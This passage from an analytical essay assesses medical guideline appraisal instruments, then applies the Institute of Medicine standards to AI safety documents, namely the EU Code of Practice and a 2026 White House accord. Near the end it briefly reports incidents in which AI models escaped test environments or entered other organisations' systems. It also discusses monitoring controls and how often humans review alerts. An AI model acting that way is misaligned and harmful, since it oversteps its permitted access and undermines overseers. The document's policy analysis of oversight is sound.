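The two human experts agreed with each other at 0.75, so the workbook closed more than half of the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and that figure, and about half of the gap for o1-mini. On the six knee surgery guidelines, DeepSeek-R1's agreement with the published scores was 0.71, between the figures for the slow and the fast expert. The model took less than five and a half minutes per guideline. Six guidelines on one operation are too few to show that the method works throughout medicine.

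The models also sometimes cited sections that did not support their ratings, or interpreted ambiguous passages with too much confidence. Mao and colleagues suspect that without detailed guidance, a model may rate a guideline higher for phrases such as "systematic search" without checking what the panel searched. They recommend using models for a first pass, with experts checking the ratings.

All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones are now available, so these figures probably understate how well a current model could match human appraisers. But the main objection to the instrument would remain, because a better model would still be scoring what the guideline's producer chose to write down. Easier scoring could make that problem worse, since a producer could run a draft through a model repeatedly and polish the methods section until the score was high, without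 changing how the panel worked. The best protection is to have appraisers check some of the claims against the search records, declarations and comment log.

### AGREE III and TRUSTGUIDES

Two groups are working on new instruments. AGREE (2025) announced on 8 September 2025 that an international consortium had begun developing AGREE III, with funding from the Canadian Institutes of Health Research. The consortium explained in an editorial, *It's time for an update* (Akl, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), that it wants the new version to take account of living guidelines, fairness between groups of patients, wider involvement of the people affected, and the use of AI in making guidelines. It also plans more training and supporting tools, which could improve agreement between appraisers if they include worked examples like those in Mao and colleagues' workbook.

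The second project, TRUSTGUIDES, would score individual recommendations. Arienti, Neumann and colleagues (2026) published its protocol, *Assessing the trustworthiness of health guidelines recommendations*, in September 2026. They distinguish trustworthiness from good method, and count transparency, independence and applicability as part of trustworthiness. The planned tools would cover subjects including the certainty of the evidence, the strength of the recommendation, conflicts of interest and whether the advice is still current. Scoring each recommendation would prevent a bad one from being hidden by a long document's average score.

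Arienti and colleagues plan to choose the items through a review of existing instruments, focus groups and repeated Delphi surveys. They will then measure agreement between appraisers, compare the results with AGREE II and GRADE ratings, and test language models against a human standard. These are the right tests, but comparison with AGREE II can show only whether the new scores resemble the old ones. A stronger test would have appraisers score recommendations that later trials confirmed or overturned, without knowing the outcomes, and then check whether the confirmed ones scored higher.

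Researchers were still using AGREE II in the second half of 2026. Mao and colleagues used it in a study published that August, and the TRUSTGUIDES protocol treats it as an established point of comparison.

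## Whether guidelines meet the standards, and who checks

AGREE II came out a year before the Institute of Medicine's eight standards, so a good AGREE II score does not show that a guideline meets them. The Institute recommended that the National Guideline Clearinghouse show readers how closely each guideline in its catalogue followed the standards. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the federal agency that ran the catalogue, commissioned an instrument for this purpose.

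### NEATS and its critics

Jue, Cunningham and colleagues (2019), in *Developing and testing the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's National Guideline*, turned the standards into a 15-item instrument called NEATS (National Guideline Clearinghouse Extent of Adherence to Trustworthy Standards). Three items have fixed answers and cover whether the guideline names its funding source, whether its panel included several professions, and whether one panel member was an identified methodologist. Appraisers rate the other 12 from 1 to 5. These cover conflicts of interest, patients' views, the search for studies, study selection, synthesis, the certainty rating, benefits and harms, each recommendation's supporting evidence, strength and wording, external review, and updating.

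At least 80% of the people surveyed about each item thought it a good measure of the standards. Trained reviewers also agreed fairly well, with a weighted kappa of 0.73, Jue and colleagues report. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.)

NEATS is more lenient than the standards behind it. It covers nine of the Institute's 20 requirements, according to *Determining Extent Adherence to the IOM Standards in AHRQ's NGC*, a notice that AHRQ posted in 2017. The missing requirements include the limit on members with conflicts, the public draft and the written record of responses to reviewers. If nearly everyone on a panel consulted for a drug's manufacturer, the guideline could still get 5 out of 5 for conflicts if it disclosed the ties and described how the panel managed them. The Institute also requires a patient on the panel, while NEATS also gives credit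 for asking patients about priorities or citing research on their preferences. Jue and colleagues say they simplified some criteria so that it would be practical to score the many guidelines in the catalogue.

*Modifications to the NEATS instrument for more appropriate and reproducible assessment* makes the more basic criticism that several items measure whether a guideline reports a step, not whether the step was done well. Reviewers who searched one database several years ago with poor search terms could satisfy the item on searching by reporting this. The example is slightly unfair because the NEATS guidance does mention multiple databases, but the guidance doesn't tell appraisers to check whether the search was recent or matched the panel's questions. It also gives them little help in distinguishing a "good" rating from a "very good" one.

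The critics therefore rewrote the items. The table paraphrases five of the changes.

| Subject | NEATS | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | Disclosed and managed | Disclosed and appropriately managed |
| Search | Lists databases, search terms and dates | Fits the questions, uses enough databases and is up to date |
| Study selection | Gives the number of studies and a summary of the criteria | Also has clear criteria that fit the questions, and two people screening |
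| Strength of recommendation | Rating takes account of benefits, harms and evidence | These factors and patients' values appropriately informed the rating |
| Updating | Describes a procedure | Sets an adequate time frame and adequate criteria |

The modified version has ten items, eight of them rated on the five-point scale, where 4 means acceptable. For each item, appraisers answer a series of set questions to reach a rating. If the answer to the first question is no, or the guideline doesn't give the information, the item gets the lowest rating. The critics treated four items as critical: conflicts of interest, study selection, synthesis of the evidence and the strength of recommendations.

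They made these changes for a single research project and never formally validated them. The new version also does not cover intellectual conflicts of interest. It is still an improvement, because a producer can no longer earn a good rating by candidly describing bad work. But appraisers still rely on the guideline and its supporting documents, so they cannot detect bad work that a producer describes as good.

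### Guidelines from 2010 and 2022

That project, *Trustworthiness of treatment clinical practice guidelines has modestly improved* (Ghadimi, Guyatt and colleagues, 2025), compared 70 guidelines from 2010, the year before the standards came out, with 70 from 2022. The researchers picked both groups at random from English-language treatment guidelines that drew on a systematic review, and two reviewers independently scored each one.

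| Measure | 2010 | 2022 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the four critical items, out of 5 | 2.28 | 2.74 | 0.46 (0.13 to 0.79) |
| Average for all items | 2.20 | 2.52 | 0.32 (0.08 to 0.56) |
| Guidelines averaging 4 or more on the critical items | 2.9% | 18.6% | 15.7 points (5.8 to 25.6) |

The percentages in the last row represent two guidelines in 2010 and 13 in 2022. This is a large relative increase, but 57 of the 70 recent guidelines still averaged less than the acceptable score on the items that matter most. The sample was also favourable, because it excluded every guideline without a systematic review.

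A minority of producers may account for most of the improvement. If the 11 extra guidelines in the top group had each gained two points, they would have raised the average by about 0.31, or two-thirds of the total gain. The other guidelines would then have improved very little over the 12 years.

Disclosure of funding and the handling of financial conflicts improved most. Conflict rules had plenty of room to improve because few organisations met the Institute's requirements when it issued them (Brems, Davis and Clayton, 2021, *Analysis of conflict of interest policies among organizations producing clinical practice guidelines*). The search, selection and synthesis of studies improved less. The other five items, which cover panel composition, the strength of recommendations, wording, external review and updating, changed little or not at all.

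Differences in effort probably explain part of this pattern. A society can disclose its funding in one sentence, while external review takes months. Effort is a poorer explanation for the lack of progress on the strength of recommendations, which is more worrying because a panel that already has a systematic review needs little extra work to match its wording to the evidence.

The comparison cannot show that the standards caused any of the improvement. AGREE II appeared in 2010, more producers adopted GRADE over the same period, and the RIGHT reporting checklist followed. Any of these could have improved guidelines whose producers had never read the Institute's report. Guidelines were also improving in some respects before 2011, as Grilli and colleagues had found for the 1990s. With only one year of scores before the standards, nobody can tell whether progress sped up afterwards. A better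 test would track scores for several years before and after 2011, or compare producers who adopted the standards with similar ones who did not.

The standards might also have done more good than the figures indicate. If they persuaded some producers to commission a systematic review for the first time, those producers' guidelines would have entered the 2022 sample and could have lowered the average because the producers were inexperienced.

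### Osteoporosis, COVID-19 and the world's guidelines

*Screening for osteoporosis* (Hayawi, Graham and colleagues, 2018) scored 33 osteoporosis screening guidelines published between 2002 and 2016 against both AGREE II and the Institute's 20 requirements. Quality did not differ significantly between guidelines published before and after either set of criteria appeared. The guidelines did best on systematic reviews, strength ratings, wording and transparency, and worst on updating, external review and panel composition. Only 13 of them dated from before 2011, so the study could easily have missed a modest gain like the one Ghadimi and colleagues found. It also covered only five years after the standards appeared, and societies may revise a guideline only every few years.

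The two sets of criteria sometimes gave different results, most of all on rigour. Four more guidelines rated as high quality under the Institute's requirements than under AGREE II. One reviewer scored all the guidelines against the Institute's requirements, and counted a standard as met if a guideline fulfilled more than half of the standard's parts. Under that rule, a guideline could meet the standard on conflicts of interest even if its panel exceeded the limit on members who have them.

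Compliance also drops when producers are in a hurry. *Adherence of Clinical Practice Guidelines for Pharmacologic Treatments of Hospitalized Patients* (2021) applied NEATS to 32 guidelines on drugs for COVID-19. Only five followed best practice, according to Boyles, a medical reporter. Doctors needed advice within weeks and trials were still under way, so some shortcuts were reasonable, but naming the funder and declaring conflicts would have taken little time.

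The broadest review is *Advancing guideline quality through country-wide and regional quality assessment of CPGs* (Mc Allister, Florez and colleagues, 2023), which collected 57 studies that had used AGREE instruments to appraise a country's or region's guidelines, 2,918 guidelines in all. Editorial independence, the domain that covers funders and competing interests, scored lowest. The highest regional score for it was only 46%, compared with 62% for rigour of development. Richer countries tended to score higher for rigour, and no study covered a low-income country.

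AGREE II gives a low score to a guideline that does not report its funding, and a panel with no conflicts may not have mentioned that it had none, so these figures do not show that most of the world's guidelines are corrupt. About half of the studies also chose guidelines by topic, so the 2,918 are not a representative sample. The result contrasts with the progress on disclosure between 2010 and 2022, but the two findings are compatible. The review covers guidelines from many years and countries, while the English-language guidelines in the later comparison had all met a systematic review requirement.

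### Which standards producers still accept

Low compliance could mean that producers are careless or that the standards are too demanding. Wolfkiel and colleagues surveyed guideline professionals about the standards. In a general survey of 22, only two thought the standards met current and future needs. Another 25 assessed each of the 20 requirements. The table gives the share who thought a requirement "holds now and in the future".

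| Requirement | Still holds |
|---|---|
| Public account of methods and funding (1.1) | 96% |
| Written record of responses to reviewers (7.3) | 96% |
| Strong recommendations that someone can audit (6.2) | 92% |
| Members give up affected investments (2.3) | 64% |
| Limits on members and chairs with conflicts (2.4) | 64% |
| Systematic reviews that meet the companion standards (4.1) | 56% |
| Help for patients to take part (3.3) | 48% |
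| Patient and patient advocate on the panel (3.2) | 40% |

Respondents mostly accepted the documentation requirements but had more doubts about those that restrict whom a producer may appoint or set how much research it must pay for. In comments, respondents called the standards rigid and costly, and some asked whether higher standards make guidelines better or only more expensive. Respondents also wanted practical help with conflicts of interest, especially intellectual ones.

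With 25 respondents, each person's answer changes a result by four percentage points. The researchers approached people they knew through professional groups, and some of the largest producers never replied despite repeated requests. The respondents came from more than 41 organisations, a fair share of the 75 or so American producers that had issued at least two guidelines in the previous two years, but they answered for themselves and not for their employers.

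The survey respondents were also judging rules they have to follow. A producer who finds it hard to recruit patients has a reason to call the requirement to involve them outdated, and no patients took part in the survey. The complaint about cost still deserves an answer, because money spent meeting a standard could instead pay for another guideline or an update to an old one.

### Does compliance improve the advice?

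There is little direct evidence on whether the standards work. In 2011, the Institute's committee knew of no experiment that had tested their effect on patient care. The surveys of compliance do not provide this evidence either, because none of them followed patients or checked recommendations against later trials.

The invented heart tablet shows why an experiment on patients would be so hard. The tablet cuts hospital admissions from 100 to 80 per 1,000 patients a year. If following the standards leads one panel in ten to recommend the tablet when it otherwise would not have, and half of doctors follow the recommendation, the standards prevent an average of 20 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 admission per 1,000 patients a year. A trial would need about 1.4 million patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 100 admissions to 99. A smaller study that found no effect would therefore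 be weak evidence that the standards don't help patients.

The effect on recommendations is easier to study. Ghadimi (2025), in *Identifying Methodological Gaps in Treatment Guidelines and Advancing Evidence Synthesis*, argues that weak systematic reviews can lead to conflicting advice, citing guidelines on which antibiotic to use first for pneumonia. This is plausible, since panels that have read different parts of the literature may well disagree. The osteoporosis guidelines also differed substantially in some of their recommendations. But better reviews would not resolve disagreements that come from different values, as the one over testing for coeliac disease probably did. Agreement between guidelines doesn't prove their quality either, because panels can all make the same mistake.

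The indirect evidence is stronger for the standards on panel membership and clear wording than for the one on conflicts of interest. The case for the rules on updating and external review rests mostly on common sense. A producer with a small budget could reasonably put a balanced panel and a sound evidence review first, but should not call the result fully compliant.

### Gatekeepers and volunteers

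The Institute had no power to enforce its standards. Most producers adopt them voluntarily, and a medical society that ignores them can still publish. Organizations that list, publish or endorse guidelines add pressure when they refuse ones that don't meet the standards.

In June 2014, the National Guideline Clearinghouse tightened its criteria and began accepting only guidelines that documented a systematic review, including the search, the selection of studies and a synthesis of the results. Guidelines also had to assess the benefits and harms of the recommended care and the alternatives. *What a difference a year makes* (Nix, 2015) describes the first year from the viewpoint of the official in charge. Many of the guidelines that staff reviewed failed, mostly because they lacked a systematic review. The element most often missing was a synthesis of the evidence. Some producers said they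 couldn't meet the criteria and stopped taking part. Others were still changing their methods, so fewer guidelines came in.

The clearinghouse then held 2,403 guideline summaries. It dropped any guideline more than five years old, and 486 summaries, a fifth of the total, were due to reach that limit in 2015. Most of their producers would have to meet the new criteria to keep their guidelines in the clearinghouse.

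Stricter inclusion criteria improve the clearinghouse's catalogue but do not necessarily improve guidelines, because a rejected guideline remains on its society's website and doctors may go on using it. The clearinghouse's staff also spent many hours showing individual producers where their methods or reporting fell short, and Nix saw early signs that submissions would recover. That help may have improved quality more than the rejections did, though nobody measured either effect.

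The clearinghouse had little time to use its new instrument, NEATS. AHRQ announced its launch on 16 November 2017, in ECRI's *U.S. Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality Launches New Clinical Guideline Assessment* (2017). The site closed eight months later because its federal funding had ended, according to *AHRQ* (2018), a news item from the American Academy of Family Physicians.

ECRI, the non-profit that had run the clearinghouse under contract, set up a private successor called the ECRI Guidelines Trust. A $2.4 million grant from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation made it free to the public, and it soon covered more than 700 guidelines, the trade magazine 24x7 reported. Its entry criteria are close to the clearinghouse's, and each fully accepted guideline gets a scorecard derived from NEATS (Sender, 2019, *ECRI Institute Guidelines Trust*). ECRI continued to promote the collection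 in its *Building a better guideline*.

The private version is a weaker check in two ways. A producer must approve the inclusion of its guideline, so a society that expects a bad scorecard can stay out. ECRI may also list a guideline that meets only some of the criteria as a plain link with no scorecard, which Sender found confusing for readers. Producers can publish their own scores, which is useful but voluntary, and those that do well have a reason to do it. For example, the Canadian Task Force, which writes guidelines on preventive care, posts a colour-coded table of its ECRI scores that includes a colour for the lowest rating.

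WHO has a stronger check because it controls its own publications. Its Guidelines Review Committee, set up in 2007, examines the plan for a guideline and later the finished text, and WHO departments need its approval to publish. Checking the plan is important because a panel cannot fix a badly chosen question or its members' conflicts of interest after two years of work. However, the committee is part of the organisation whose work it judges, and its decisions do not bind anyone outside WHO.

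Certification is a third option. A certifier can approve individual guidelines, as Australia's national health research council does, or approve a producer's methods and trust it to apply them, as NICE did in England from 2009. Certifying the producer is cheaper but easier to abuse, because producers do not always follow their own rules, as Campsall and colleagues found with conflicts of interest. A certifier of producers would need to spot-check their finished guidelines.

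American producers surveyed by Wolfkiel and colleagues reached no consensus on certification or on who should look after the standards. Almost half favoured an independent non-profit body, and 88% wanted routine reviews of the standards. Wolfkiel and colleagues call the Institute committee's earlier recommendations to federal agencies on these matters largely ineffective or unheeded.

Voluntary adoption seems to have produced a minority of good guidelines and many poor ones. A gatekeeper can put more pressure on producers, but only on those who want what it offers, and the pressure ends if the gatekeeper loses its funding. Gatekeeping would work better if insurers or journals refused to rely on guidelines without a published assessment, because producers could not easily do without both.

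### The dismissal of the US vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises CDC on who should receive which vaccines. Its recommendations influence insurance coverage if CDC adopts them. Since 1993, the committee has also decided which vaccines the federal Vaccines for Children programme pays for. Working groups review the evidence, and the committee then discusses it in public using a framework that covers benefits, harms, values, cost, equity and feasibility. This account comes from Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, in IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). The committee therefore already followed much of the Institute's standards.

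In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all of the committee's members and appointed new ones. He argued that the committee had persistent conflicts of interest and had become a rubber stamp for vaccines, and that only a complete change would restore public trust. Concern about conflicts of interest is legitimate in principle, because a vote by this committee can be worth a great deal of money to a manufacturer.

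Opponents answered that members already had to declare their interests and sit out votes that affected them. Several medical and public health organisations sued, challenging the new members' qualifications and how Kennedy had appointed them, and arguing that some recommendations were inconsistent with the evidence. One plaintiff was the Infectious Diseases Society of America, whose 2006 Lyme disease panel had itself faced accusations of conflicts of interest.

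The Institute's standards would not have called for dismissing everyone, even if Kennedy was right about some of the members, because they deal with conflicts person by person. Removing a whole panel also removes members who have no conflicts, along with the committee's experience. The replacements have to pass the same tests, including those for intellectual conflicts. Someone who has published research claiming that a vaccine is dangerous is no better able to judge it impartially than someone who led its main trial.

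In September 2025 the new panel recommended against giving children under four the combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and postponed a vote on the timing of hepatitis B vaccination (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*). The federal government overhauled the whole childhood vaccine schedule in January 2026. In March a court blocked the changes to the schedule and the panel's membership.

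A new charter in June 2026 narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines and put more emphasis on other ways to prevent disease. Critics feared that this could let Kennedy restrict access further (CIDRAP, *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*). In August President Trump signed an executive order calling for childhood shots to be spread over separate visits, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026). An executive order is not a guideline in the Institute's sense, whatever its content, because no panel has to weigh a systematic review before the president signs it.

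In September, Stobbe (2026) reported in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* that CDC's vaccine recommendations had stopped, although the Food and Drug Administration had approved a new flu vaccine that tested well in older adults. Walensky listed other unanswered questions, including whether to vaccinate infants earlier than usual during a measles outbreak. She also said that CDC had not discussed its recommendations on seasonal respiratory vaccines since 2024.

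The legal position could still change. In October, appeal judges questioned the order blocking Kennedy's appointments, and one could not tell what authority it rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. In November, the committee could not meet, and the health department was accepting nominations for new members until 31 December 2026, according to IDSA Reporter.

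This case exposes a gap in the standards, which regulate whom a producer may put on a panel but not when it may remove them. A producer could choose a balanced panel, publish every declaration of interests and commission an excellent review, then replace the members because it disliked their advice. Fixed terms and a rule that members can be removed only for a published reason would offer some protection, while still allowing the removal of someone who had hidden a conflict.

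Professional societies, including the American College of Physicians, have meanwhile issued their own vaccine recommendations. Another group, the Vaccine Integrity Project, publishes its search protocols so that outsiders can check its evidence reviews. Doctors can judge this work without having to trust a federal official or a society's reputation. But the societies lack the committee's resources and cannot decide what Vaccines for Children covers. Jason Goldman, the College's immediate past president, called their efforts a necessary "Band-Aid" but not a long-term solution.

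## How AI safety best-practice documents are produced today

AI developers also receive safety advice from governments, expert groups and each other. Two prominent best-practice documents are the safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.) Neither document was written with medical standards in mind, but the table applies the Institute of Medicine's eight standards to both because an engineer told to change how a model is tested has the same reasons as a doctor to ask who made the recommendation and on what evidence. "Not stated" means that the public accounts of the drafting do not settle the question.

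| Standard | EU safety and security chapter | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency | Partly met | Not met |
| 2. Conflict of interest | Partly met | Not met |
| 3. Panel composition | Partly met | Not met |
| 4. Systematic reviews | Not stated | Not stated |
| 5. Evidence and strength | Not met | Not met |
| 6. Wording | Partly met | Partly met |
| 7. External review | Partly met | Not met |
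| 8. Updating | Partly met | Partly met |

### Who wrote the EU chapter

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply. According to the European Commission, the Code has three separately authored chapters, and the one on safety and security applies only to the few providers whose models are advanced enough to fall under the Act's rules on systemic risk. A provider that doesn't sign the Code still has to obey the Act, so the Code carries more weight than most voluntary advice.

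Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has nine named authors, who were the chairs and vice-chairs of three of the Code's four working groups. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the rules for these models, selected and appointed them. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website about the EU AI Act, they describe themselves as independent AI experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking.

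Many more people took part in the working groups. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited model providers, companies that build those models into their own products, other industry bodies, civil society organisations, copyright holders, academics and independent experts.

Whether this counts as a balanced panel depends on whether the panel was everyone in the working groups or only the nine. The working groups had a broad membership, but it included companies that the text would bind. Treating the nine as the panel fits better, because they presented the drafts and the others sent in feedback. The companies were then outside commenters, like a drug manufacturer responding to a draft guideline, which the Institute allows. Nine is also a reasonable size, according to research on group judgement. But the nine served as experts, and none of them represented the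 public or the businesses that depend on the models. The chapter therefore only partly meets the standard on panel composition.

It handles conflicts of interest better than a text that AI developers had written for themselves would. But calling someone independent does not disclose their shares, research grants or former employers, all of which the Institute's standard covers. The standard also covers intellectual conflicts, which present a harder case in this chapter. Yoshua Bengio, one of the three chairs, is a leading AI researcher who has warned publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A company that thinks the danger is exaggerated could object that he had made up his mind before drafting began.

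Bero and Grundy would answer that holding an opinion is different from being paid. It would also be hard to find anyone who knows this field well and has no view on its risks. Bengio was one of nine drafters, and the objection would be stronger if all nine shared his view. That is a reason to check the balance of opinion across the group instead of disqualifying individuals.

### Three drafts and their comments

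The chairs circulated three drafts. Comments on the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* were due by noon on 28 November 2024. The Commission published the second draft on 19 December, and the chairs asked for comments by 15 January, a 27-day period that included Christmas and New Year. Comments on the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) were due by 30 March.

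Three rounds of feedback are more than most medical societies offer, and they let people whose objections to the first draft were rejected raise them again. However, in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs acknowledged that they had had little time since receiving feedback on the first draft and had therefore concentrated on clarifying the text and adding essential details. By comparison, the second Lyme disease panel took public submissions on a single guideline for 180 days. Some haste was understandable because the chairs, unlike the Lyme panel, had a legal timetable to meet, but people who had raised fundamental objections in November had reason to wonder whether anyone had considered them by December.

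Anyone could read the drafts, but only participants in the working groups and observers of the plenary, the assembly of all participants, were invited to comment. Someone who first heard of the Code when the second draft came out was not invited. This falls short of the Institute's seventh standard.

The European Commission attributes the improvements in the third draft to feedback on the second. It describes a more streamlined structure, with two commitments on transparency and copyright for all providers and 16 on safety and security for providers of the most advanced models. This general explanation does not replace a comment log, which would be particularly useful here because many commenters would later have to comply with the text or compete with companies that did.

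The third draft began the last round of drafting, so the final changes came after the last general call for comments. This is normal in medicine too, but it means outsiders may have had the least chance to question the most consequential edits.

### Consultation instead of an evidence review

The public account of the EU drafting is mostly about consultation. Consultation can show that a measure is impractical or a definition ambiguous, but it can't show that a measure works, just as a survey of cardiologists couldn't show that the invented heart tablet keeps patients out of hospital. The chapter does not rate the certainty of the evidence behind each measure, so a provider cannot tell which measures are based on research and which on the drafters' judgement. The chapter therefore fails the fifth standard and gets only partial credit for transparency, even though its authors and drafting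 stages are public.

AI safety documents should rate the evidence for their recommendations even when it is thin and the rating will be low, as with rare tumours in medicine. One defence for leaving ratings out is that there is little evidence to rate, because research on whether a given safety practice prevents harm from AI is young and companies release new models faster than anyone could run a long trial.

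A better defence is that the chapter serves a legal purpose. The AI Act already required these providers to manage systemic risk, and the drafters had to specify how. A regulator needs to know whether a company has complied, and a conditional recommendation that sensible people may decline would be awkward to enforce. That is a reason to avoid conditional wording, but drafters can still make a measure binding while admitting that the evidence for it is weak.

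The legal purpose helps with wording. The third draft paired each high-level commitment with more detailed measures for carrying it out, which an auditor can check. The chapter still falls short on wording, because it has no strength ratings for the wording to reflect. The AI Act provides for revision by requiring the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of codes of practice "as appropriate", but readers cannot look up the date of the latest evidence search, as the eighth standard requires.

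### The International AI Safety Report and other guidance

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might manage them. The report avoids recommending policies, so it is more like the evidence review that a guideline panel receives than a guideline. It would be unfair to fault it for not grading the strength of recommendations, and the Institute's companion standards for systematic reviews are a better basis for assessing it.

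A panel writing rules for AI developers could start from the International AI Safety Report, but it would still need answers to narrow questions, such as whether testing by outsiders before release uncovers more dangerous behaviour than a company's own testing. A broad survey of the field may mention the relevant studies without comparing the two kinds of testing or rating how certain the difference is.

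Bengio's two roles also illustrate a trade-off familiar to producers of medical guidelines. Someone who has led an evidence review can explain it to the people drafting the rules, but may be slow to notice its faults. The Institute's committee therefore preferred separate teams in regular contact.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Frontier Model Forum also publish guidance on advanced models. NIST is a government agency that commonly releases drafts for public comment. The Forum is an industry body founded in 2023 by OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, so it has an institutional conflict of interest when it writes guidance, much like a medical society whose members perform the procedure under review. These facts don't establish how either body produced a particular document, so each document has to be checked individually.

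### The companies' accord with the White House

The White House accord is very short. President Trump published it as two pages, one of which was signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories were the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most advanced ones, should set up four layers of control:

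1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and are also meant to stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
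4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company leaders had drafted the list of principles. If so, everyone who wrote the principles had a stake in them. A medical panel made up entirely of drug company executives would fail the Institute's standards on both conflicts of interest and membership.

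The comparison with clinical guidelines is a little harsh. A drug company profits when doctors follow favourable advice, whereas these companies took on costs. A company also does not need a systematic review before promising to hire an auditor. But the companies had an interest in making commitments that were easy to keep, and in showing that new laws were unnecessary. It is also reasonable to judge the accord as advice to the whole industry, since it covers what companies with frontier models should do, not only what the six companies will do.

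The accord's origins are otherwise unclear. Scribner and colleagues reported that the full details had not been released when Trump announced the agreement, so the public had no draft to comment on. At one page, the text is also too short to set out the benefits, harms and evidence for each layer. The wording earns partial credit because anyone can check whether a company has an external auditor, though checking whether its controls are "working" would be much harder. The accord also earns partial credit for updating. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and the text acknowledges that governments may eventually turn the measures into law, but it sets no review date.

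Some of the content responds to real failures. Mascellino links the language on hacking to incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got out of their test environments or into other organisations' systems. Incident reports are legitimate evidence, and in medicine they often prompt a new guideline. They show that a problem exists, but not whether four layers of oversight would have prevented it.

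### Objections to self-regulation

Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Nobody announced a way of enforcing the accord between the White House and the developers. Trump called it "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other, because their businesses would be at stake if something went wrong. He also said the models were too complex for outsiders to examine easily. Zuckerberg described the accord as a start and said the companies would do more.

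Trump's point about complexity is a good reason to include company engineers in the discussions, but a weaker reason to let their employers decide. Medicine has handled the same problem by letting specialists with conflicts of interest advise but not vote. His point about reputation has some merit, since a serious accident could ruin a company. But the kidney anaemia and sepsis guidelines show that sponsors will risk their reputations when a lot of money depends on the advice, and a company can also hope that a rival will have the accident first.

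Three of the signatories had already begun work on a more permanent arrangement. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was creating a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to launch the body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

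Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies modelled it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under the oversight of a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Without similar oversight, the AI companies would run the body that certifies their own auditors.

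The companies can fairly reply that this was not their first choice. Stan reports that they had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Among critics, Bill Gates said that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also spoke against leaving oversight to the companies.

Government involvement does not guarantee an open process either. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), smaller AI developers were unhappy in August 2026 that the administration was keeping a separate set of rules for frontier models private. Small companies cannot prepare for a test they haven't seen, while larger rivals that attended the White House meetings could at least ask about it. This lack of transparency is a problem even if the rules are excellent.

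### The minimum standards due in January 2027

The September accord had no deadlines. The six companies agreed on some on 3 December 2026, when they met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

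Little is known about what the minimum standards will contain. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers to controls that monitor models' alignment "around critical areas" and keep the models from accessing digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. It gives no thresholds and does not name the people writing the standards.

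The phrase "minimum internal standards" suggests that each company will write its own standards. But the companies also promised to meet regularly and establish best practices, which points towards a shared text. The planned standards authority might supply one, but nothing public links it to the January deadline, and it may not exist by then. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX were also not among the three companies reported to be founding it.

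It matters considerably whether there is one standard or six. Suppose that one company's standard requires a person to investigate every alert that a model has tried to reach an outside system, while another's requires a person to look at only one alert in 20. Both companies could truthfully announce in January that they had minimum standards, and both could pass an audit that checked only whether they followed their own rules. Outsiders would learn that the companies kept their word, which is useful to know because medical guideline producers often don't, but they wouldn't learn which company was safer.

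The order of the deadlines adds to the difficulty. The companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so the auditors may start without final standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing. The board committees aim to review compliance by the day the standards must be in place, which could leave them with almost no record to review.

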